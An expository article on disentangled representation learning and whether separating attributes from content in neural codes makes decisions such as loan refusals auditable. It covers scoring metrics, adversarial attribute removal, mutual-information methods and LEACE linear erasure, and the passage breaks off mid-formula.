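# Separating content from attributes in neural representations as a way to make decisions auditable

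## What it means to separate content from attributes

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that trains neural networks to keep different properties of their input apart. An ordinary network trained on photographs of faces may well learn to detect the person's sex, the turn of the head and the direction of the light. But it usually spreads all three over the same internal numbers, so no single number can be matched to one property. A disentangled network would represent each property in separate numbers. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), a survey of methods for making neural networks understandable, lists this among the ways to build a network that is easier to explain. IEEE's *Disentangled representation learning*, a short overview of the field, gives easier auditing as one of the motives for the work.

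A colour photograph of a face, 64 pixels wide and 64 high, can be represented as a list of 12,288 numbers, three for each pixel. One network, the encoder, turns that list into a much shorter one of, say, 256 numbers, called the latent representation or code. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the photograph from the code. Training adjusts both networks until the rebuilt picture is close to the original, so the 256 numbers have to hold most of what makes this face differ from other faces. The training doesn't determine where in the code any particular information goes. A classifier that decides something about the person can use the same 256 numbers as its input. *A Tutorial on Learning Disentangled Representations in the Imaging Domain* (Liu, Sanchez and colleagues, 2021) describes learned models in general as an encoder followed by a stage that turns the code into the output the task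 requires.

A factor is any property that varies between inputs, such as pose, age or lighting. An attribute is a factor that somebody has named in advance and labelled in the training data. Content is everything in the input that the attributes do not cover.

The choice of labels therefore determines what counts as content and what counts as an attribute. If a team labels sex and age in a set of photographs, the smile is part of the content, but another team could label the smile in the same photographs and leave sex in the content. People usually make this choice before training starts. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) assumes that the target factors are known in advance and notes that most earlier approaches do the same. Liu and colleagues think it is unrealistic to identify every factor of a street scene, and they use knowledge of the problem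 to pick out the ones that matter. In *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, Almudévar and Ortega (2024) reserve the word "factor" for properties that bear on the task and call the rest nuisances. If the task is to describe fruit, its colour is a factor and its shadow is a nuisance, but the reverse is true if the task is to tell the time of day from the picture. A property that nobody thought to label therefore stays in the content, even if a decision depends heavily on it.

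### Two definitions

On the intuitive definition, a code is disentangled if each factor has its own part of the code and changing that part changes only that factor. For example, changing the number for the smile in a code for a face changes the mouth in the decoded image but not the hair, pose or lighting.

Almudévar and Ortega point out that researchers have stated this condition in two directions. Some require that a change in one number of the code correspond to a change in one factor. Others require that a change in one factor alter only one number. If two numbers both track the smile and nothing else, the code meets the first requirement but not the second. The reverse can happen when a single number tracks both the smile and the glasses. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) compare many more variants in a common mathematical language in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of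 Disentanglement*.

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) defines disentanglement in terms of changes instead of properties. Its example is a small grid world containing one object, which can step left or right, up or down, or around a circle of hues. If the object steps off one edge of the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge. Each kind of step alters only one aspect of the world. The paper calls such changes symmetry transformations, a term from physics for changes that keep some property of a thing intact. Given a particular way of sorting the transformations into sets, a code is disentangled if it splits into parts that are each affected by only one set.

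They also give a code that does this. It represents the horizontal position, the vertical position and the colour each as a point on its own circle. In a grid with $N$ columns, a step to the right turns the first point by $1/N$ of a full circle and leaves the other two points unchanged. Each point takes two numbers to specify, so the code uses six numbers for three factors. The definition allows this because a part may have as many dimensions as it needs.

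The definition also rules out some separations, even between properties that are easy to name separately. For example, a code cannot have separate parts for rotation about the x, y and z axes of a solid object, because the result depends on the order of the rotations. Turning the object by 90 degrees about x and then about y leaves it in a different orientation from turning it about y and then about x. A code can at best hold all rotation in a single part.

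The definition does not specify how to sort transformations into sets. A code with one part for position and one for colour counts as disentangled if all changes of position form a single set, but as entangled if horizontal and vertical steps form separate sets. The mathematics even permits sets that mix colour with position. Higgins and colleagues assume that the structure of the world favours a natural sorting and leave the search for it to later work. That assumption looks safe in a grid world. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) applies the same definition to an object that changes in position and size. The object's identity stays the same under every transformation, and is close to content in the sense used above. It is much less clear which transformation would correspond to a person's sex or a letter's tone. For example, there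 is no agreed way to turn a woman's face into a man's without changing anything else about it.

### Invariance, independence and sparsity

Three other properties of a code are easy to confuse with disentanglement, and a code can have any of them without it.

Invariance means that the attribute is absent from the code. Liu and colleagues write this as $E(MX) = E(X)$, meaning that the encoder $E$ produces the same code for a picture $X$ after a change $M$. A system that draws boxes around cars should draw the same box for a red car as for a blue one, so its code can omit colour. A disentangled code keeps colour but confines it to one part, so every other part is invariant to colour. For this reason Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, regard invariance as a by-product of good separation. When a cup slides along a table,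 the numbers for its position change while those for its class and texture stay the same. An invariant code need not be disentangled, however. A code that gives the same number for every photograph is invariant to every attribute but doesn't separate any of them. Similarly, training an encoder against an adversary can remove sex from a face code but leave age, pose and lighting still mixed together.

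Two parts of a code are statistically independent if knowing one does not help in guessing the other. Much of the earlier literature based its definitions on independence, but real factors are often correlated. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of an encoder that puts a fruit's shape in one part and its colour in another, with no mixing. Someone who reads "banana" from the shape part can still guess that the colour is yellow, possibly green, and hardly ever red. The parts predict each other even though the code separates the factors perfectly. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives hair length and gender as a similar pair of distinct but correlated factors in faces.

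A code can also consist of independent numbers and still mix the factors. If two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ each follow a standard normal distribution, then $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ are also independent, but changing either factor changes both.

So independence is the wrong test, and there are several proposals for a better one. Almudévar and Ortega require that once an observer knows the fruit's true shape, the shape part adds no information about its colour. In symbols, $I(Z_j; \tilde{Y}_i \mid Y_i) = 0$, where $Z_j$ is the part, $Y_i$ its factor, $\tilde{Y}_i$ all the other factors, and $I$ the information that one quantity carries about another. The banana code meets this condition. Simon and colleagues count two factors as distinct if small changes in them change the pixels in directions at right angles to each other. This treats factors as continuous, so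 a yes-or-no attribute such as wearing glasses fits only loosely. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a related criterion, which identifies the true factors as the coordinates whose small changes affect the fewest entries of the observation.

A code is sparse if only a few of its numbers differ from zero for any one input, but a sparse code may not separate attributes. Suppose photographs vary in sex and in glasses, and a code has four numbers, one for each combination: woman with glasses, woman without, man with, man without. Exactly one number is active for each photograph, which is as sparse as a code can be. If the woman puts on glasses, one number switches off and another switches on, but neither stands for glasses alone. The grid-world code of Higgins and colleagues is completely separated but not sparse. Each of its three parts is a point on a circle, which is never at the centre,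 so all three are always active.

### Scoring a code by hand

Eastwood and Williams define two scores, one for each direction of the intuitive definition. Disentanglement is high if each dimension of the code (each number in it) encodes only one factor, and completeness is high if each factor is encoded in only one dimension.

Computing these scores requires data in which the true value of every factor is recorded. One encodes each input, trains a simple model to predict each factor from the code, and measures how much each dimension contributed to each prediction. With a linear model, the contribution is the size of the weight; with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, it depends on how often the trees split on that dimension. The table below shows invented values for three code dimensions and two factors. Each column adds up to 1, as *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues,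 2022) requires in its restatement of the scores.

| | Pose | Sex | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Dimension 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Dimension 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Disentanglement works along the rows. Divide each entry by its row total to get shares $P_{ij}$, then compute

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij},$$

where $K$ is the number of factors, here 2. The sum is the negative of the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. With this base for the logarithm the entropy runs from 0 (everything on one factor) to 1 (an even spread).

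- Dimension 1 has shares 1 and 0. The entropy is 0, so $D_1 = 1$.
- Dimension 2 has shares 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.811, so $D_2 = 0.189$.
- Dimension 3 has shares 0.1 and 0.9. The entropy is 0.469, so $D_3 = 0.531$.

The overall score weights each dimension's score by its row total as a fraction of the whole table's total, so a dimension that predicts nothing doesn't count. Here the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which gives an overall score of $0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.189 + 0.5 \times 0.531 \approx 0.60$.

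Completeness is calculated the same way down the columns, except that the base of the logarithm is now the number of dimensions, 3. Pose has shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.817 and a score of 0.183. Sex has shares of 0, 0.1 and 0.9, which give an entropy of 0.296 and a score of 0.704. The unweighted average is about 0.44. Sex is therefore encoded mostly in dimension 3, while pose is spread over all three dimensions, with its smallest share in dimension 3.

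Neither score measures how much information about the factors the code holds. Eastwood and Williams measure this with a third score, informativeness, which is the error in predicting the factors from the code. Eastwood and colleagues describe a code that mixes all the factors evenly into every dimension. A linear model recovers every factor from this code without error, even though the code's disentanglement score is 0.

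In their own test, Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 pictures of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values, and trained several models on them. With a linear predictor, principal components analysis, a classical linear method, scored 0.29 for disentanglement. A variational autoencoder, an encoder and decoder trained with a penalty that keeps the code close to a simple bell-curve distribution, scored 0.67. With a random forest as the predictor, the same two codes scored 0.50 and 0.86. The ranking stayed the same, but both scores rose substantially even though the codes had not changed, so a score means little unless the predictor is reported with it. A low completeness score is not always a fault. One variant of the autoencoder scored only 0.14 for the angle around the teapot, partly because angles are circular and a single number represents them badly.

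The scores cannot show whether content is separate from attributes, because the table has columns only for factors with recorded values, and content has no recorded values. On real photographs, the scores can show whether sex and age are in separate dimensions, but not whether an unlabelled property shares a dimension with sex.

The scores are also correlational, so they show where information is in the code but not what happens when someone changes part of it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined both questions in two small language models, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers rewrote the models' internal numbers with sparse autoencoders, networks that produce a longer code in which few numbers are active at once. Disentanglement was high, but completeness was low, since a classifier generally needed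 about ten numbers per concept before its accuracy levelled off. They then increased the number that correlated best with a concept and measured what changed in the model's final layer. The intended concept changed, but so did many unrelated ones. The average effect on the intended concept was between 0.25 and 0.84 times the combined effect on the others, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. Some of the unintended effects may be due to the size of the increase, which took the number to five times the highest value seen in the training data. On the other hand, the sentences came from an artificial grammar with only four labelled concepts, which should have made clean separation easier than in ordinary text.

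## The argument that separated factors make decisions accountable

If a network keeps sex, income and debt in separate parts of its representation, an examiner can read how much each contributed to a decision and can change one part to see whether the decision changes. This method depends on five premises.

- Naming: people can list the factors that matter and label them in advance.
- Separation: training can put each named factor in its own part of the code and keep it out of the rest.
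- Mediation: the network computes its decision from those parts.
- Meaning: each part holds what its label says and nothing more.
- Use: reading or changing the parts answers what an audit asks.

Separation and Meaning overlap. A trace of the applicant's sex in the income part violates both, whereas a trace of something nobody labelled, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, violates only Meaning.

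### Who has made the argument

Gilpin and colleagues want explanations to be both understandable and complete, meaning that someone could use them to predict the system's behaviour in many situations. A full list of a network's operations is complete but useless to a reader. ResNet, a common image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion operations per picture. A disentangled code, they suggest, can supply the nodes for a graph or decision tree that shows how the network reaches its decisions. They propose testing such a code by checking whether the network recovers the known factors of an artificial dataset. Passing this test would be evidence for Separation, but a network could pass it and still compute its decisions from something else.

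Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, make "complete supervised disentanglement" the fifth of ten grand challenges for their field. They write the goal as a constraint on a neuron $n$ in a layer $l$:

$$\text{Signal}(c, n) = \text{Signal}(c, l).$$

The left side is the information about a concept $c$ that passes through the neuron, and the right side is all the information about $c$ that passes through the layer. If the two are equal, no information about $c$ passes through the layer outside that neuron. The paper's example is a network that classifies a room as a bedroom because its "bed" and "lamp" neurons are active.

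Rudin and colleagues warn that training a separate classifier for each concept, though an easy way to get a lamp neuron or a bed neuron, is "not a good strategy". The network may need only the light from a lamp, not the lamp itself, so a lamp classifier could make it less accurate. Good classifiers also don't guarantee Separation, because the bed neuron can recognise beds correctly and still carry information about lamps.

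They also describe how far the methods of 2021 were from the goal. One of these, concept whitening, aligns some of a layer's neurons with labelled concepts but leaves the others unconstrained, so they can carry information the labels don't cover. In a dataset of skin lesions, the labels may have omitted the concept that the network relied on to recognise malignancy. The step from concepts to final output also often remained a black box, whose workings people cannot follow.

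More recently, Adebayo (2024) argued in *Interpretable Intelligence* that developers have to engineer models to be auditable from the start, because ordinary training does not constrain how a model organises what it learns. Adebayo heads Guide Labs, a company that builds language models around named concepts.

### Four questions for an audit

What would an auditor want to know? Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked at the explanations that American law demands from people. They concluded that an explanation should show how far a given input influenced or determined the outcome. Their questions about main factors and about changing a factor, together with their warning about proxies, give four questions to ask about a decision:

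1. Did the decision use the attribute?
2. Did the attribute act through a proxy?
3. Would this person's result have differed if the attribute had been different?
4. What else drove the decision?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also ask why two similar cases got different decisions. An auditor could answer that by comparing the two cases' separated codes part by part.

### One loan decision

A hypothetical bank might use a network that reads a year of an applicant's account transactions and a letter about the purpose of the loan. Rudin and colleagues recommend disentangled networks for raw data like this. For an ordinary application form, where every entry already has a meaning, they recommend simpler models such as decision trees.

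The code has named parts for income, debt, payment record and sex, and a remainder for the content. The bank adds the four named parts with fixed weights to get a score, and approves the loan if the score is at least 0. For income, debt and payment record, a value of 0 represents the average applicant.

| Part | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Debt | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
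| Payment record | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sex (woman 1, man 0) | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Score | | | −0.1 |

The bank refuses the loan. If all five premises hold, the auditor can see that the decision used the applicant's sex, which lowered her score by 0.3. Changing that value from 1 to 0 raises the score to 0.2, so the bank would have approved the loan. Debt lowered her score the most. Proxies are harder to assess, because separate factors can still be correlated. If women in the bank's data earn less on average, the income part will lower their scores on average even though it contains only income. But the auditor can see that the effect comes from income, and can dispute whether the bank should rely on it.

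Now suppose the bank sets the weight on sex to 0. The applicant's score should rise to 0.2, and she should get the loan.

If Separation is false, she may still be refused. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a system can easily reconstruct a person's sex or age from shopping patterns, and the account transactions contain many such patterns. Suppose the payment-record part is 0.3 lower for women than for men who have paid equally well. Hers is then 0.2 instead of 0.5, and her score is −0.1 again. The auditor sees a weight of 0 on sex, changes the sex value, finds no effect, and wrongly concludes that sex played no role. In fact, sex affected the score through the payment-record part, which acted as a proxy. A careful auditor could discover this by comparing men and women with the same actual record, because the bank has labels for sex.

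A failure of Meaning can produce the same reading of 0.2. Suppose the payment-record part has also picked up the applicant's monthly transfers to relatives abroad, which nobody labelled. An auditor asked what else drove the decision would mistakenly blame her payment record. This mistake is harder to find than the trace of sex, because without labels for the transfers, the auditor can't compare people who make them with people who don't.

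If Mediation is false, all four parts may be accurate and add up to 0.2, while a second path runs from the transactions straight to the score and subtracts 0.3. The auditor can see that 0.3 is missing, but can't tell whether the decision used her sex. It would be worse if an ordinary network made the decision and the named parts were only displayed beside it, because the table would then describe nothing that happened. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) use this premise to define interpretability by design, which requires the readable components to lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. They still accept designs with a side path, on the grounds that these trade some fidelity for better performance.

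Naming factors doesn't help if the applicant suspects that the bank refused her because she took parental leave. Nobody labelled parental leave, so no part of the code stands for it, and the auditor can't check whether the decision used it or whether another part is a proxy for it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues make the same point about looking for proxies for age in data that never recorded age. They add that the parties to a lawsuit often settle which terms matter only after the decision has been made. Awkwardly, this means the bank has to collect data on sex to show that its decisions don't use it.

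The use premise can fail even when the other four hold. In the original decision, changing the sex value gave a score of 0.2, which is the score of a man with the same income, debt and payment record. But if the applicant had been a man, he might also have earned more, and the income part would have changed too. So the 0.2 shows only the effect of changing the sex value alone, which may differ from the result this person would have had as a man. A more complicated scoring network may also give an unreliable score if the altered code describes a kind of applicant that was rare in the training data.

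### Explaining an ordinary network instead

The main alternative is to train an ordinary network and explain its decisions afterwards. LIME, one of the best-known methods, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Other methods search for a small change that would reverse the decision, such as $1,000 less debt.

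Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, grant that post-hoc explanations have two advantages, in that they don't limit the model's complexity or require its owner to disclose the model. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that regulators treat the explanation system as separate from the system that decides. The bank could then keep its model secret, while a regulator measured how often the explanation and the model agree, including after small changes to the input.

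The bank also wouldn't have to accept a less accurate model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her best example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. This is strong evidence for data in tables, but it doesn't show whether language models can also be interpretable without losing accuracy. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for understanding and steering language models, reports that models with built-in interpretability typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

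Rudin's main objection is that an explanation fitted to a black box has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, the model would be unnecessary. An explanation can also predict the model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If she is right, ProPublica was wrong to infer from its model that COMPAS used race directly.

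Adebayo reports a cruder failure, in which fifteen methods for showing which parts of a picture influenced a classifier still gave plausible results after he replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers. Methods for finding separate concepts inside a trained network have a different problem. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, a post about the company's own language model, notes that there are infinitely many ways to split a network's internal numbers, and nothing in the trained network singles out one of them. Both sources have a commercial interest in the alternative to these methods.

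Bordt and colleagues worry more about motives. A bank doesn't want to help an applicant contest a loan refusal. Since many different explanations fit the same decision, the bank can pick a convenient one, and an outsider can hardly detect the choice. This is a serious objection to relying on the bank's own explanations. Using a separated code only partly addresses this objection, because the bank would also choose which factors to name and how to train the encoder.

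The network can still be tested directly. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest changing only the applicant's race in the input and running the model again. Rudin's objection about fidelity doesn't apply to this test, because it uses the model itself rather than an approximation. Gao and colleagues accept that intervening on a network's internal components gives more faithful explanations, though they find it hard to combine many small effects into an account of the whole model.

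The direct test is easy when race or sex is a box on a form. But the invented bank's network takes transactions and a letter as input, so the auditor would need a second set of both that differs only in the applicant's sex. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a security system that recognises faces, where the test requires a face that is similar in every way except gender. Producing such a pair requires a network that can change one factor without changing the others. So for raw inputs, the rival strategy needs Naming and Separation too. *Disentangling Influence* (2019) proposes achieving them in a second network that the auditor uses for testing, so the bank's own network can stay as it is.

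## Removing a labelled attribute from the code

The usual way to pursue Separation for a labelled attribute is adversarial removal. It trains the encoder alongside a second network that predicts the attribute from the code, and changes the encoder until those predictions fail. *Disentangling Influence* uses this kind of training for its audit network. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) used it to edit photographs of faces.

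### Fader Networks

The encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a code of 2,048 numbers. The decoder $D$ receives this code and also the photograph's labels $y$, for example 1 for glasses and 0 for no glasses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the rebuilt picture is from the original:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \lVert D(E(x), y) - x \rVert^2.$$

After training, a user should be able to encode a photograph of someone without glasses, change the label to 1, and get the same face with glasses.

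With this loss alone, changing the label does nothing. The code already contains information about the glasses, because the encoder stores whatever the decoder needs to rebuild the picture. The label adds no information, so the decoder learns to ignore it. If the code held no trace of the glasses, the decoder could get them only from the label. One could enforce this separation directly by requiring the same code for two photographs of a person, one with glasses and one without, but the training data contain no such pairs.

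Lample and colleagues therefore add a discriminator, a network that predicts the labels from the code. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{dis}} = -\log P(y \mid E(x)),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true label. The encoder and decoder share a combined loss:

$$L = \lVert D(E(x), y) - x \rVert^2 - \lambda_E \log P(1-y \mid E(x)).$$

The last term is small when the discriminator confidently predicts the wrong label, $1-y$. The weight $\lambda_E$ sets how much this term counts relative to reconstruction accuracy.

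Each training step makes two updates:

1. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the discriminator to lower $L_{\text{dis}}$.
2. Hold the discriminator fixed and adjust the encoder and decoder to lower $L$.

The discriminator is updated only once after each change to the encoder, because retraining it fully each time would take far too long. Full retraining would be ideal, since the encoder would then always be trained against the best possible discriminator.

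If $\lambda_E$ is too large, the encoder also discards information about the rest of the face and the pictures become blurry, while a value that is too small gives the label little effect. Lample and colleagues started with a weight of 0, which trains an ordinary encoder and decoder, and raised it steadily to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 steps. Without this slow rise, the discriminator's term affected the encoder too strongly, even at low weights, probably because an untrained encoder can most easily keep the attribute out of the code by putting very little into it.

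The model was trained on CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Paid crowd workers then compared its results with those of IcGAN, an earlier face-editing model. Some workers judged whether a picture was a real photograph or computer-generated, and others judged which value of the attribute it showed.

| Share of judgements (%) | Mouth open or closed | Smile | Glasses |
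|---|---|---|---|
| **Judged a real photograph** | | | |
| Original photographs | 92.6 | 87.0 | 88.6 |
| Fader Networks, rebuilt without a change | 88.4 | 75.2 | 78.8 |
| Fader Networks, attribute swapped | 79.0 | 31.4 | 45.3 |
| IcGAN, attribute swapped | 11.4 | 22.9 | 9.6 |
| **Judged to show the intended attribute** | | | |
| Fader Networks, attribute swapped | 66.2 | 97.1 | 76.6 |
| IcGAN, attribute swapped | 10.1 | 9.9 | 47.5 |

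Fader Networks did much better than IcGAN, but no edit scored well on both how natural it looked and how often workers saw the intended change. Edits to the mouth usually looked natural, but workers saw the change only two times in three. Workers almost always saw edits to the smile, but fewer than a third of those pictures looked real to them. They viewed the pictures at only 64 by 64 pixels, which may have hidden some flaws. Lample and colleagues didn't test whether an edited face still looked like the same person, because the model rebuilt unedited faces so accurately.

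### Testing whether the attribute has gone

The ratings are of the pictures, but an auditor needs to know whether the code still contains the attribute. The discriminator's accuracy is a poor guide to that.

If the discriminator is right about glasses in only 10% of photographs, the code still reveals them, because reversing its answers makes them right in 90%. If half the people wear glasses, only an accuracy of 50% is consistent with a code that hides them. But the encoder's loss in Fader Networks keeps falling as the discriminator goes from uncertain to wrong. The term $-\log P(1-y)$ is 0.69 when the discriminator gives the wrong label a probability of 0.5, and only 0.11 when that probability is 0.9. The discriminator's later updates tend to correct such a reversal, but its accuracy at any one moment may be misleading. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic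 Attributes from Text Data*, therefore treat accuracies below 50% as just as informative as those above it. One of their classifiers identified writers' gender with 42.8% accuracy, which becomes 57.2% when its answers are reversed.

Even if a discriminator's accuracy is exactly 50%, another classifier may still find the attribute in the code. Suppose two numbers in the code are each either 1 or −1, and they are equal for people with glasses and opposite for everyone else. Neither number alone carries any information about glasses, and logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, learns to give everyone the same prediction. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for people with glasses and −1 for everyone else. Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018) state in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* that a classifier may fail because it is weak or badly trained, but if any classifier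 succeeds, the attribute is still in the code.

Elazar and Goldberg ran this test on text. They had credit ratings and hiring in mind, but found no suitable public data, so they used tweets. They trained encoders for two tasks, judging whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. During training, they also trained a discriminator to predict the tweet author's race, gender or age from the codes, and trained the encoder to prevent this. Each attribute had two values, split evenly across the tweets, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the codes. The attacker had the same design as the discriminator and was trained on the same tweets.

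| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy without removal (%) | Attacker's accuracy after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Removal took away about 60% of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the best case and about a sixth in the worst, even though the discriminator's own accuracy was around 50% in all four cases, which would suggest complete removal. On 166,000 tweets not used in the training, the attacker's accuracy for sentiment and race rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. The race labels make this a hard case for removal, because an earlier project had inferred them from each author's location and wording, so the language of the tweets predicts them unusually well. The gender and age labels came from people's public profiles, so they don't have this problem.

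An attacker with 56% accuracy exposes little about most authors, but some tweets leaked more than others. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times, and at least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets. They were right about 776 of these, or 82%. Many of those 776 tweets contained dialect spellings, and they tended to use rarer words than the tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suspect that training adjusts the code for rare words too seldom to remove what they reveal. If so, average accuracy understates the risk for people who write in a distinctive way.

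They also tried larger discriminators and several discriminators at once. Larger ones helped in some cases but not in others. Using five reduced the attacker's accuracy for sentiment and race to 54.8%, but with ten, the encoder couldn't learn its main task. Removal was harder when the share of each racial group differed between positive and negative tweets. The attacker then reached 60.6% accuracy against the standard discriminator, 58.6% against five, and between 63.8% and 69.4% against larger ones. A bank's data would probably be unbalanced in the same way, since repayment rates are rarely identical across groups.

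Subramanian and colleagues found a far larger gap when they tried to remove sentiment from the codes of reviews. As they raised the discriminator's weight from 0 to 10, its accuracy fell from 89.5% to 51.9%, but a new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the finished codes, still reached 85.2%. At a weight of 0.1, the discriminator's accuracy was 57.6% and the new classifier's was 94.5%, close to the 97.7% that another classifier achieved on the original text. Much of the difference probably arises because the discriminator has to keep up with an encoder that changes at every step, whereas the later classifier trains on fixed codes.

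Subramanian and colleagues then dropped the discriminator and trained a rewriting model by back-translation. The model rewrites a review with different attributes, such as negative instead of positive sentiment, then rewrites the result with the original attributes. Training brings this second rewrite close to the original review. The code can still hold the old sentiment, as long as the decoder learns to overwrite it. Human judges preferred the model's rewrites to those of an earlier method in 54.4% of comparisons and the earlier method's in 20.8%, with no preference in the rest. Adding a discriminator back barely changed control over sentiment on full restaurant reviews (86% instead of 87%), but it lowered a score for wording shared with the original from 54.5 to 45.5.

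Successful edits, including the face edits in Fader Networks, are therefore no evidence of Separation, because the decoder may respond to the label while the rest of the code still contains the attribute.

### Minimising mutual information

A real guarantee has to cover classifiers that nobody has tried yet, because someone can always train a new attacker later. In theory, mutual information offers such a guarantee. It measures how much information one part of a code contains about another, and if it is zero, no classifier can predict one part from the other. Zhao (2026), in *Disentangling Representation using Attributes-based Gaussian Estimation for Medical Sound Diagnosis*, uses mutual information in a model that detects COVID-19 from cough recordings.

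The model is a variational autoencoder with a code of 30 numbers. Six are for the type of cough, eight are for its severity, and 16 are for everything else. A small extra network turns each label into a Gaussian distribution, and training pulls the matching part of the code towards it. Another term in the loss is meant to reduce the mutual information between the 14 attribute numbers and the other 16.

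Computing mutual information exactly would require the joint distribution of the two parts, which is unknown, so Zhao uses an estimate with three terms. A low estimate doesn't prove that the true value is zero. The printed formula for the total loss subtracts the estimate, which would reward overlap between the parts. This is probably a misprint, since Zhao reports that the estimate fell during training.

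The evidence for separation is also weak. After filtering, Zhao had 720 recordings, cut into 2,850 segments. A classifier using the whole code found 99.0% of the COVID-19 cases, but one using only the 16 remaining numbers found 75.9%. This drop shows that the attribute numbers help with the diagnosis. Zhao also takes it as a sign that the separation worked, but the other 16 numbers could still contain traces of cough type and severity. Zhao then plots the whole code in two dimensions and finds no clusters by cough type or severity. The whole code includes the 14 numbers that are supposed to contain those attributes, so the lack of clusters isn't evidence that the other 16 are free of them. Training an attacker to predict the attributes from the 16 numbers would have been a much better test, but Zhao doesn't report one.

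### Linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", offers a narrower but provable guarantee. It edits the codes of a finished network without retraining it. After the edit, no linear classifier can predict the attribute with a lower loss than a classifier that gives everyone the same answer. The guarantee holds for any convex loss, the standard kind, including the one used in logistic regression.

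The guarantee holds exactly when every group has the same average code. A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's average code. With a convex loss, the group's average loss is at least the loss at that average output. So if women and men have the same average code, no linear classifier can predict gender with a lower average loss than one that gives everyone the same output.

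LEACE achieves this with the smallest possible change to the codes, measured by average squared distance:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu).$$

Here $x$ is the code, $\mu$ is the average code, and $W$ rescales the code so that it varies equally in all directions. $P$ picks out the directions in which the group averages differ, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no attribute there is at most one such direction. If women score higher on average than men along it, LEACE sets everyone's score to the overall average and leaves the other directions unchanged.

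The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. The code with two numbers that are equal for people with glasses already satisfies the condition, because both numbers average zero in both groups. LEACE would therefore leave it unchanged, and a small neural network could still learn to detect glasses by multiplying the two numbers. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear classifier without destroying the code is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that the guarantee holds only for the data used to calculate the group averages. Linear classifiers do no better than chance on those data by construction, so testing them there provides no evidence about new people.

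*LEACE* reports a test on short biographies labelled with gender and profession, using codes from BERT, an early language model. After erasure, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance. An existing profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased codes, its accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158, reversing most of the fairness gain even though gender was still linearly erased.

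He and colleagues prove a result that may explain this. Suppose 80% of men and 60% of women in the bank's data repaid their loans, and the code has a number that is 1 for everyone who repaid and 0 for everyone else. Among people who repaid, and among those who didn't, sex can't be inferred from this number. But the number averages 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women. Deleting the number would remove this difference, but also the bank's prediction. Adding 0.2 to every woman's number would equalise the averages, but then women who repaid would have 1.2 and men who repaid would have 1.

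More generally, if the average code depends only on the outcome, the gap between the sexes is

$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

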